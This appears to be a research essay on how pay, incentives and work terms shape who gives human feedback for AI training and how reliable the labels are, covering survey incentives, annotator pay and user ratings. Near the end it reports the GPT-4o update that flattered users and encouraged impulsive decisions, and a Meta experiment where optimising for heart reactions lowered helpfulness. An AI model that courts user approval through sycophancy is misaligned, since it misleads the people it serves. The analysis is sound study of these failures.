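In *Incentives*, Pforr (2016) cites a review of 292 surveys in which the odds of a reply were 71% higher with prepaid than with promised incentives. If 40% of people would reply for a promised payment, about 53% would reply if paid in advance. People may see prepaid money as a sign of appreciation and want to return the favor. But promised payments can also work. Pforr cites a review of 32 studies in which promises of $15 to $35 increased response rates.

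AI raters are almost always promised pay rather than given it in advance, so the large effects of prepayment in mail surveys are weak evidence of how well a given rate will recruit them. But Singer and Kulka report that incentives make the most difference when the task is burdensome and few people would otherwise take part. Both conditions apply to labeling, which takes much longer than a typical questionnaire and which few people would do all day for nothing.

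The evidence on who responds is less consistent. One review covered nine studies of whether payment brings in more people from underrepresented groups, such as those with low incomes. Three suggested that it did, five found no significant effect, and one had mixed results. The amount may partly explain the differences. In a US Census Bureau survey, $20 was much more effective at recruiting and keeping Black households and households in poverty than other households. A survey of older Americans offered $100 to individuals, or $200 to couples, who had repeatedly refused to take part. The people this attracted had about 25% more wealth than other participants. A small payment is worth more to someone with little money, and busy, well-paid people may respond only to a large one.

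The form of payment also matters. *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive* describes a web survey in which $2 up front and another $3 later produced a higher response rate and less bias than $5 up front. Splitting the payment worked with cash but not with Amazon gift cards, so developers can't assume that credits will attract the same people as money.

Payment could also change the answers of people who would have taken part anyway. In *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys*, Pforr, Singer and Ye (2013) found weak signs that paid respondents skip fewer questions, and occasional effects on answers that depend on mood. In one consumer survey, people who received money seemed somewhat more optimistic about the economy. In a survey of college graduates, payment made a significant difference to only 8 of 148 questions, about as many as chance would produce.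 A good mood might lead a rater to give more thumbs-up, but it should matter less when they compare two answers, since it would make both seem better.

### When more participation means more bias

An experiment in Norway shows why a survey doesn't always become more accurate as more people answer it. In April 2020, soon after the country went into lockdown, its statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about their work. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) used this survey to study who replies and why. They randomly assigned people a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed the survey online. This promised incentive was worth between nothing and $11 on average.

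The agency also had employers' records of jobs and earnings for everyone it invited, including those who never replied, so the researchers could compare the survey's results with the truth, which is rarely possible. With no prize, 45.7% of people took part. With a 7% or 10% chance of winning, 51.6% did, but these participants were even less like the whole population.

The error in a survey's average depends on two things:

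error = share who don't take part × (participants' average − nonparticipants' average)

The table applies this to monthly earnings before the lockdown, which averaged $3,096 in the population. The figures for nonparticipants can be calculated from the other numbers.

| | No prize | 7% or 10% chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Share who didn't take part | 54.3% | 48.4% |
| Participants' average earnings | $3,670 | $4,030 |
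| Nonparticipants' average earnings | $2,620 | $2,110 |
| Difference between the two groups | $1,050 | $1,920 |
| Error in the survey's average | +$570 | +$930 |

The prize slightly reduced the first part of the formula but nearly doubled the second. The error also made it seem that the lockdown had hardly affected employment. In the group with the best chance of a prize, 58% of participants had a job after the lockdown, compared with 57% of all adults before it. Employment had actually fallen by 7 percentage points.

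Because Dutz and colleagues assigned the prizes at random, they could also estimate what the people drawn in by a prize were like. Out of every 1,000 people offered no prize, 457 took part, and about 34 of them (7.5%) said they had applied for unemployment benefits. Out of every 1,000 offered a good chance of a prize, 516 took part, and about 54 of them (10.4%) said they had applied. The prize therefore brought in 59 more people, about 20 of whom had applied for benefits. That is around a third, compared with 7.5% of those who took part without a prize. The one-third estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of more than 11 percentage points, but the difference is statistically significant.

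These extra participants were more likely to have had a job before the lockdown, and the lockdown hit them harder. Perhaps they suddenly had more time and needed the $110 more. They were not noticeably less honest. Across the survey, 98% of answers about applying for benefits matched official records, and accuracy hardly varied with the prize, so the prize's main effect was on who answered.

Reminder emails changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues concluded that some people had seen the invitation and didn't think it was worth their time, while others had never noticed it. More money could persuade only the first group. Similarly, a chatbot user who closes every pop-up without reading it won't respond to an offer of $20 to rate an answer.

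The Norwegian results come from a single survey during an unusual crisis, and in the study of community involvement, payment made the sample more representative. But other ways of encouraging people to respond can also make a sample less representative. In one experiment on exit polls, which ask people how they voted as they leave the polling place, some interviewers carried clipboards with the logos of major news organizations and handed out matching pens. More voters agreed to answer, but the additional respondents were disproportionately Democrats, which made the results less accurate.

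### When anyone can sign up

The Norwegian agency chose whom to invite. Most online panels let anyone join through an advertisement or website and take as many surveys as they like, for a small reward each time. Mercer (2026) explains in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that this encourages people to finish as many surveys as possible without reading the questions. People can't sign themselves up for a survey that uses a random sample.

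Mercer works for Pew Research Center, an American polling organization that recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses. In late 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that the figure was 3% when Pew asked its own panel the same question.

 

In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic. Mercer suggests that people may falsely claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers often look for these groups. A developer that gives extra weight to a scarce group may therefore amplify answers from people who don't belong to it.

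In November 2024, Mercer surveyed 11,114 people from an opt-in source and compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. The first used trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist (6% said they had). The second was a commercial screening system that checks people's answers and devices. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter list.

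| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | Average advantage of being listed first | Harris's lead over Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | 0 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Commercial screening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Voter list | 64% | 12% | 9 points | 7 points |

Trap questions did about as well as the commercial system while removing far fewer people. Matching respondents to the voter list made the data worse, mainly because about half the sample wouldn't give a name and address. Of those who refused, 3% said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. A labeling company that requires proof of identity may likewise lose careful people who value their privacy.

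More surprisingly, the last column shows that removing bogus respondents made the estimate of the election result less accurate, since Trump won by about 2 points. Many of the bogus respondents seem to have simply named the winner, which hid that the sincere respondents included too many Harris voters. A developer that removes careless raters could similarly uncover a bias in the ones who remain.

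If a developer shows two chatbot answers in random order, a rater's habit of choosing the first one adds only random error. Bogus respondents favored Trump regardless of the order of the names, so randomizing the order would not have removed the error they introduced.

### People who answer again and again

Sincere raters can distort the results too if a few of them provide most of the labels. Suppose ten people label full-time and provide 300 labels each, while 90 others provide ten each. The ten full-timers supply 77% of the labels. If they prefer the longer of two answers 70% of the time and everyone else prefers it 40% of the time, the longer answer wins 63% of the labels. If every person counted equally, it would win 43%. The developer can fix this by limiting how many labels each person provides, or by giving less weight to labels from frequent raters.

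Raters' preferences may also change with experience. Someone who has read thousands of chatbot answers could get tired of a cheerful opening that a new user finds charming, or come to like whatever the instructions reward. Giving every rater equal weight wouldn't correct for that, so a developer might need to keep recruiting new ones.

Payment can affect who stays in a survey, even after the payments stop. The Census Bureau survey that offered some households $20 did so only for the first interview. By the sixth interview, 24.8% of these households had dropped out or never taken part, compared with 27.6% of those offered nothing. The people a developer attracts at the start may therefore shape its pool of raters for a long time.

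Being paid once might also make people expect payment in future. In another survey, 31% of people who had not been offered money six months earlier thought respondents should be paid, compared with 51% of those who had been offered $5 and 77% of those who had first refused and then accepted $20 or $25. This last group may have cared more about money to begin with. Pforr, however, concludes that the few studies on this question show no such change in expectations.

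### Who the paid raters have been

OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered an optional demographic survey. The largest groups among them were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%), about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Since fewer than half of the contractors replied, these figures may not represent the whole group.

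Later projects recruited more widely. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains the opinions of 1,500 Prolific users born in 75 countries. Community Alignment, released in 2025, has raters from the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy. But raters from many countries aren't necessarily typical of those countries. A Kenyan who has joined an online research platform and can work in English may have more in common with its British members than with most Kenyans.

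The same pay can also attract people for different reasons in different places. A dollar an hour would interest few people in Switzerland but could be a reasonable wage elsewhere. Haralabopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2019) suspected in *Paid Crowdsourcing, Low Income Contributors, and Subjectivity* that workers in poorer countries were more likely to rush through subjective tasks for the money. They asked crowdworkers which emotion, if any, a word or short phrase evoked. Six people labeled each item, and nobody could label more than 1% of the collection.

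The researchers found that most workers from countries with a GDP per person below $10,000 labeled everything either "joy" or "none". This is strong evidence that they weren't reading the items. Even if 99% of the items had deserved one of those labels, a worker who labeled 600 of them honestly would have had only a 0.24% chance of never needing another label. When the researchers excluded everyone who used a single emotion for more than 40% of their labels, only 36 of 187 workers remained, and the number of labels fell from more than 50,000 to fewer than 11,000.

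They then took 1,555 items that the first group had overwhelmingly labeled "joy" or "none" and gave them to 112 workers from countries with a GDP per person above $30,000. The first group had strongly agreed on "joy" for 1,055 of these items, but the second group did so for only 42. Haralabopoulos and colleagues took the second group's more varied answers as a sign of better work.

This comparison is much weaker evidence that income made the difference. The researchers chose items on which the first group had agreed unusually often, so a second group from the same countries would probably have agreed less too. The items had no correct answers to check against, so the more varied answers could also have come from people clicking at random. Only 32 of the 112 workers from richer countries (29%) passed the 40% test, compared with 19% of the first group, so most workers in both groups failed.

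A country's GDP is also a poor guide to a particular worker's income, and the two groups may have differed in their command of the language or their experience with such tasks. The researchers would have had to vary pay at random within each country to find out whether money was the cause. Excluding raters from poorer countries would remove people whose views a developer needs if its chatbot has users there.

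### What reweighting can and can't fix

Survey researchers usually give more weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented in a sample. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its users prefer short or long answers, and pays a panel that is much younger than those users. With weighting, the developer would count the older panelists' answers more heavily.

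| Age | Share of users | Share of raters | Weight | Prefer the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 40% |
| 35 to 64 | 30% | 15% | 2 | 55% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% |

Without weights, the short answer wins only 44% of comparisons. With them, the result is

0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 55% + 0.2 × 80% = 52.5%

which is what the users as a whole prefer. The correction has a cost, because a few older raters now have a large influence on the result. With these weights, 1,000 labels from different people give about as much precision as 584 labels from a sample that matched the users.

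Now suppose the panel has no raters over 64. That group's weight would be 20% divided by zero, so weighting can't make up for their absence. If the developer weights the other two groups correctly, it estimates that 45.6% of users prefer the short answer. If it also gives the older users' share to raters aged 35 to 64, the estimate is 47.5%. Both estimates put the long answer ahead, although most users prefer the short one.

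The developer doesn't know how many of the older users prefer the short answer, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36.5%, if none of them do, to 56.5%, if all of them do. Dutz and colleagues calculated similar limits for the Norwegian survey. Using only the participants' data, they could say that between 30% and 83% of adults had a job before the lockdown.

Weighting can fail even when every group is present, because the raters in each group may not resemble the users in it. Suppose the over-64s who join online panels are unusually keen on computers, and only half of them prefer the short answer. The weighted result would be 46.5%, even though the weighted sample would match the users' ages exactly.

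In a survey in Norway, Dutz and colleagues found no significant differences in age, sex, schooling or immigrant status between people who took part without a prize and those who needed one, but the two groups had very different experiences of the lockdown. Among people offered the best chance of a prize, the survey overstated the share who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points. Weighting the answers by those four characteristics increased the error to 4.6 points.

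Unlike most companies that run opt-in panels, a developer already has a list of its users. It could invite a random sample of them to compare answers and randomly offer some $5 and others $20. If the two groups preferred different answers, and checks showed that they had taken equal care, the developer would know that payment was changing whose views it heard. Similar preferences would be reassuring but not conclusive, since some people might refuse both offers, and the list wouldn't include anyone who had disliked the chatbot enough to delete their account.

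## How do the terms of data work affect the labels?

A contractor who accepts $20 an hour may earn much less. They may have to wait unpaid for work, lose the fee for a task that takes too long, or have their account suspended without warning. These terms can change the labels even if the hourly rate stays the same, because they affect how long a rater can spend on an answer and how risky it is to disagree with a reviewer.

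### Who buys feedback and what it costs

Large AI developers mostly buy feedback through middlemen. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier recruit contractors and supply their work to OpenAI, Meta and others. Chinese developers also use American suppliers, and Forbes estimated that the six largest of these developers spend about $500 million a year with them, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

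General rating work is often poorly paid, even in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, presents a survey of 160 American data workers, including people who rate search results and chatbot answers. Respondents reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The organizers recruited them through social media and networks of workers, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and the figures may not hold for the whole workforce.

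Pay can be far lower elsewhere. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, describes a woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents a task. Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

Experts can earn much more. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the rates on platforms' public job boards. The table shows its lowest and highest median rates among the platforms for three fields in December 2026.

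| Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, all kinds | $15 | Median that survey respondents reported |
| Law | $20 to $141 | Advertised |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 to $180 | Advertised |
| Software and IT | $30 to $110 | Advertised |

Contractors can earn little in a week even when the advertised hourly rate is high. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and has also said that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. According to Moneywise, Bloomberg reported that Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day in total. If the weekly and daily figures describe the same period, the average is about $470 a week per person, which is less than five hours' pay at $100 an hour.

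### Why low pay doesn't drive workers away

In a competitive market, an employer that paid too little would lose its workers to rivals. Economists call an employer's power to hold wages down monopsony, and they measure it by the elasticity of labor supply, which is how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. If a 10% pay cut drives away 1% of workers, the elasticity is 0.1. A lower elasticity means the employer has more power.

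Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated this elasticity at about 0.1 for Mechanical Turk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), using two methods that their 2018 working paper describes in detail.

The researchers first examined about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to see whether workers took the better-paid ones sooner. A simple comparison would be misleading, because employers may pay more for tasks that people dislike. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict each batch's pay and how long it would stay available, based on its description and other details. They then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled sooner than predicted. Batches that paid 10% more than predicted filled only about 0.8% faster.

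They also reanalyzed five experiments that had randomly varied pay, including Ho and colleagues' image-matching task. In another, researchers offered three groups of 600 workers 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether a product review was positive, and 357, 351 and 371 workers accepted, respectively. Raising pay by two-thirds, from 3 to 5 cents, brought in only 4% more workers.

A standard formula gives the wage that would earn such an employer the most profit:

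pay = value of the work × ε / (1 + ε)

Here ε is the elasticity. If a label is worth $1 to the employer and ε is 0.1, the most profitable wage is about 9 cents. Paying 10% more would attract only 1% more labels, but the employer would have to pay the higher rate for all of them. Dube and colleagues used a version that treats recruiting workers separately from retaining them, and calculated that workers would receive less than 20% of the value they produce.

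That figure assumes that employers fully use their power. It also comes from small tasks on one site, and a lawyer with a practice can refuse a bad offer more easily than someone who depends on Mechanical Turk. But AITraining.jobs found that for a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised over four times the pay of the worst-paying one. Some of that gap must reflect harder jobs, but competition has clearly not brought the rates close together.

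Dube and colleagues measured how many people accepted work, not how well they did it. Their results suggest that a developer could cut pay without losing many raters, so a full workforce doesn't show that the pay is adequate. The earlier experiments on pay levels did not test how pay affects the work of people who compare AI answers, so the claim that low wages produce bad preference labels is still an inference.

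### From the contract to the label

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that poor working conditions make AI systems riskier, but they did not check the accuracy of raters' labels. Their survey is more useful for showing the terms raters work under, some of which could plausibly affect the labels.

Time limits have the most direct effect. About 69% of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of this group felt that the targets were often too short for accurate work. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Raters who go over the limit are in effect paid by the task, so anyone who took ten minutes would still earn only five minutes' pay. At a rate of $15 an hour, a careful rater who needs ten minutes would earn $7.50 an hour.

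Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two chatbot answers of 1,000 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading both takes eight minutes, before checking any facts. The time limit adds random error to the labels if the rater reads what they can and guesses, and systematic error if they choose the answer with tidier headings.

Raters can sometimes skip a task they can't finish in time, and over 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally did this or passed the task on. Skipping may prevent a bad label, but the longest answers could then be rated by the people most willing to rush.

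Waiting for work can have a similar effect. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight unpaid earns $11.76 an hour overall. When tasks arrive, the fastest workers get most of them, so they may supply most of the labels.

Many raters don't know how the company judges them. Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. A little uncertainty seems to have helped Ho and colleagues' proofreaders, but they knew what counted as a typo. A rater who doesn't know what counts as a good judgment may try to guess what the reviewer would say. One former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. If the reviewer's verdict decides who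 gets paid, raters are in effect paid for agreeing with one other person, who may know less than they do.

Training matters too. Over half of respondents earned nothing for taking qualification tests, and 26% earned nothing for training. One rater said their employer "suggested" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Almost half of respondents said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't trained for. If clear rules improve preference labels as much as they improved labels in the experiment with photographs of building entrances, a company that saves money on training may be making a mistake.

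Google's instructions could also affect labels. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training might approve a clear, friendly answer that recommends the wrong dose.

Workers also risk losing the work altogether. Platforms had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay. Fear of rejection seems to have made Ho and colleagues' proofreaders more careful, but fear can also lead people to hide how they work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the feature *You Could Be Next* from The Verge and New York Magazine, is based on interviews with more than 30 workers. It describes a television writer working for Mercor who would turn off the time-tracking software while reading instructions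 and keep working unpaid after the time limit. The company's records would then understate how long the task took, which could lead the company to set the next limit too low.

Another worker, a retail specialist, had to write questions that a chatbot couldn't answer. Her time limit fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked other chatbots for help. A few such stories can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some of the copying that Veselovsky and colleagues found could come from deadlines as well as a wish for easy money.

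### Hourly pay and pay per accepted item

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of workers for about a year. The IBM researchers wanted difficult conversations for testing chatbots that look up documents before they answer. To create them, the workers asked a chatbot questions, found relevant passages and corrected its replies. Seven internal workers earned an hourly wage, and forty external workers from an annotation company earned a fee for each accepted conversation.

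The table shows averages per conversation. Higher numbers generally mean a harder test for the chatbot.

| | Pilot, hourly pay | Pilot, pay per accepted item | Main task, hourly pay | Main task, pay per accepted item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Replies corrected | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

Reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations from the main task and 69% of the external group's. The full gap was larger, because the annotation company's own checkers had already rejected 309 of the 800 external conversations. If the reviewed conversations were typical of those that passed the company's check, only about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks. The reviewers also accepted 72% of a sample of conversations written by a language model, although these drew on fewer different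 passages.

Hourly pay may not explain the difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. The internal workers could message the researchers and meet them on video calls, while the external workers got feedback only through their company. Most of the internal workers had at least five years' experience, and most of the external workers who answered a survey had less than three. The reviewers came from the internal group and may have preferred their own style.

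In the pilot, the two groups' conversations were about equally simple. The gap appeared after the researchers asked for harder conversations and explained what they meant by that, which supports their view that close feedback caused it. But the new instructions also made the form of payment matter more. Internal workers spent 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation, and external workers spent 30 to 45. Internal workers were paid for the extra time, while external workers would have earned nothing more for it unless it kept the conversation from being rejected. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that paying per conversation encourages quantity and may reduce quality, but their study can't separate this effect from that of feedback.

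### Paying experts to write the criteria

Developers have increasingly moved from asking people which answer they like to asking experts what a good answer must contain. According to *You Could Be Next*, chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code works. Developers wanted similar tests for law, finance and other fields, so they began paying professionals to write rubrics, or detailed lists of criteria for grading an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

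In the earlier example of a tenant who wants their deposit back, a lawyer might award a letter three points for stating the amount owed, three for setting a deadline, two for avoiding empty threats and one for a polite tone. The blunt letter, with an amount, a deadline and no empty threats, would score eight, and the warm but vague one would score three. A contractor or an AI judge can then grade new letters with the same list, without knowing what makes a demand effective.

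This helps explain the high pay. If a lawyer charging $100 an hour spends three hours on a rubric, the rubric costs $300. If an AI judge uses it to grade 1,000 letters, the lawyer's work costs 30 cents a letter, close to the 25 cents that AlpacaFarm paid crowdworkers for each comparison. But if the lawyer gets the deadline wrong, the judge will repeat the mistake 1,000 times. Having a second lawyer review the rubric would add much less to the cost of each grade than having one check every letter.

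For tasks that require expertise, higher pay mainly attracts people with the right knowledge. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggested that extra care can't replace that knowledge. A nurse might recognize a dangerous dose immediately, while a careful layperson could read the answer three times and miss it.

Developers benefit from workers' expertise only if they use it. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer recruited experts in biology, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else. Expertise is also less useful when there is no professional standard to apply. A poet could write a rubric for birthday poems, but it might mostly describe that poet's taste.

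A high rate doesn't guarantee good terms either. The retail specialist whose time limit fell by more than half was working as an expert. Nearly all the workers in *You Could Be Next* said that requirements got tougher as projects went on, while time and pay were reduced.

### Better terms or better training?

Training and clear rules have stronger experimental support than bonuses, as the photograph experiment and Mitra and colleagues' study showed. Data companies have good reason to monitor contractors, since some people rent out accounts or submit a chatbot's work. Higher pay alone would not stop them or help an honest rater understand confusing instructions.

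But these experiments used short tasks, and training won't let someone read 2,000 words carefully in five minutes. If a company rejects honest work without explanation, monitoring may just teach raters to imitate the reviewer. For long or difficult answers, a developer should probably give raters enough time before paying for more training or monitoring.

Whether a longer time limit is worth the money depends on the kind of error it prevents. Doubling the limit from five to ten minutes at $15 an hour raises the cost of a label from $1.25 to $2.50. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/η², where η is the share of items a rater judges with care, so the reduction in random error justifies the extra cost only if η rises by at least 41%, for example from 0.6 to 0.85. If raters already judge more than about 71% of items with care, η can't rise that much, and the developer would do better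 to buy more of the cheaper labels. If the short limit makes raters favor tidy but wrong answers, however, more labels won't help, and the extra five minutes may be worth far more than $1.25.

To find out whether deadlines or a lack of training cause rating errors, a data company could randomly assign raters to either the current time limit or a longer one, and to either the current instructions or paid training with regular feedback. All four groups would judge the same pairs, including some in which the plainer answer is clearly better. If more raters chose the plainer answer in those pairs when given more time, even without training, the deadline would be contributing to the errors. If only training helped, the company could keep the time limit and spend the money on training.

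Companies that have shortened a time limit partway through a project could start by using their own records to compare raters' accuracy on gold questions before and after the change, provided the questions were equally hard. They would need to follow the same people across both periods, because if the slowest and most careful raters had left, their departure would also affect the average.

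## What do unpaid users tell developers?

Chatbot users don't have a time limit or a reviewer to please. They also have little reason to give feedback, because rating an answer doesn't help them write a letter or fix a program. Developers therefore have to learn from the few users who rate answers, and guess what the rest thought from what those users did next.

Three studies counted different kinds of feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted the heart emojis that people added to replies from Meta's chatbot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with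 ChatGPT.

| Where | Feedback | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns |
| Google's coding assistant | A pleased or annoyed tone in the next message | About 8% of turns |
| Meta's chatbot | Heart emoji | About 0.1% of replies |
| WildChat | Praise | 1.25% of user messages |
| WildChat | Another try at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% of user messages |

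People give much more feedback in their follow-up messages than by pressing buttons, and most of it is negative. Among the Google programmers, about seven messages sounded annoyed for every one that sounded pleased.

### Buttons and votes

Someone who presses thumbs-up may want to say thank you or get more answers like this one. The developer takes the click to mean that the answer was good. But a person who asks whether antibiotics cure colds doesn't know the answer, so their click shows only that the reply convinced them. A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, or that it was right but unwelcome.

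The users who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users rate 0.4% of answers and disappointed users rate 4%, the developer gets 360 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, so only 47% of the ratings are positive. Comparing two versions of the chatbot partly solves this problem, because the same habits distort both figures. But if a friendlier tone led satisfied users to rate 0.6% of answers, the positive share would rise to 57% even though no more users were satisfied.

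Some products show two answers side by side and ask the user which is better. The choice gives the developer a preference label from the person who wrote the prompt. The label doesn't show whether either answer was good, and a user who wants to get on with the task may choose the one that is quicker to read.

Users' reasons for visiting a site also matter. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that these visitors come to evaluate models, while WildChat users were doing everyday tasks. Arena conversations are shorter and include more odd cases and poorly defined tasks. A developer that trained mainly on Arena votes might get a model that is good at impressing people who are testing it.

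WildChat's users also got something in return for letting researchers share their conversations, namely free access to OpenAI's models. But this access didn't depend on whether they commented on the answers, so it gave them no reason to invent complaints or praise.

### What people do next

Users often edit an answer before using it. If the tenant who wants their deposit back changes "soon" to "by March 1" in the chatbot's letter, the developer might infer that the draft was too vague. But the tenant may also add the size of the deposit, which they never told the chatbot. A model trained to treat that edit as a correction could learn to make up amounts. Many people also paste the draft into an email and edit it there, where the developer can't see the changes.

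Users who leave are even harder to interpret. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out that people may leave without comment because they have the answer they wanted. They may also have given up. A change of subject is just as ambiguous, though researchers sometimes have to choose a meaning for it. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model judged whether each message expressed approval, and it was instructed to treat moving on to the next stage as a good sign. This makes sense if people need a correct answer to complete each fixed stage of a task, but a chatbot user can move on at any time.

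Corrections in a user's next message are the most informative organic feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi sort them into four categories: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, explains how to fix it, or asks for something that is missing. Users have a good reason to be honest and clear, because they want a better answer and the chatbot will act on what they write.

When a user asks for a change, the developer infers that the first answer fell short, but sometimes the original request was incomplete. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been good. Comments can also be hard to turn into a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but repetitive and the other concise but full of typos. Both might get 0.8, and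 the model couldn't learn from that score what was wrong with either.

Estimates of how common such feedback is depend on what researchers count. *WildFeedback* (2024) looked for clear signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Of these, 13,582 showed dissatisfaction and 5,447 showed satisfaction. Jin and colleagues counted individual messages and included any clarification of the original request. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), the usable feedback consists mostly of short retries and follow-ups.

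Long conversations contain the most complaints. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were further attempts that included feedback, probably because many people who got a good answer had already left. At Google, conversations with an annoyed tone lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. These complaints can show a developer what to fix, but they are a poor measure of how satisfied users are overall.

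### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its existing training rewards for the GPT-4o update that it rolled back in April 2025. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off but did not specifically report sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. The company decided to trust the users' reactions.

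The release began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. Only the expert testers were in a position to notice a fault that users liked.

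OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest correction 1 point more than a flattering reply, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering reply 3 points more. If w is the weight on thumbs and the main reward gets the rest, the correction's overall advantage is

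(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

With a weight of 0.1, the correction scores 0.6 points higher overall. With a weight of 0.3, it scores 0.2 points lower, although its advantage on the main reward is unchanged. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

It also does not show that thumbs caused the failure. The update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and incorporated fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually, and it called its explanation an early assessment. To measure the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have had to compare versions that differed only in that reward. After the release, the company monitored user feedback among other signals, so that feedback may have helped reveal the problem.

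Han and colleagues at Meta ran a better-controlled test using the heart reactions that users give to chatbot replies. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used it to train two versions of a chatbot. These differed from a third version only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
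|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

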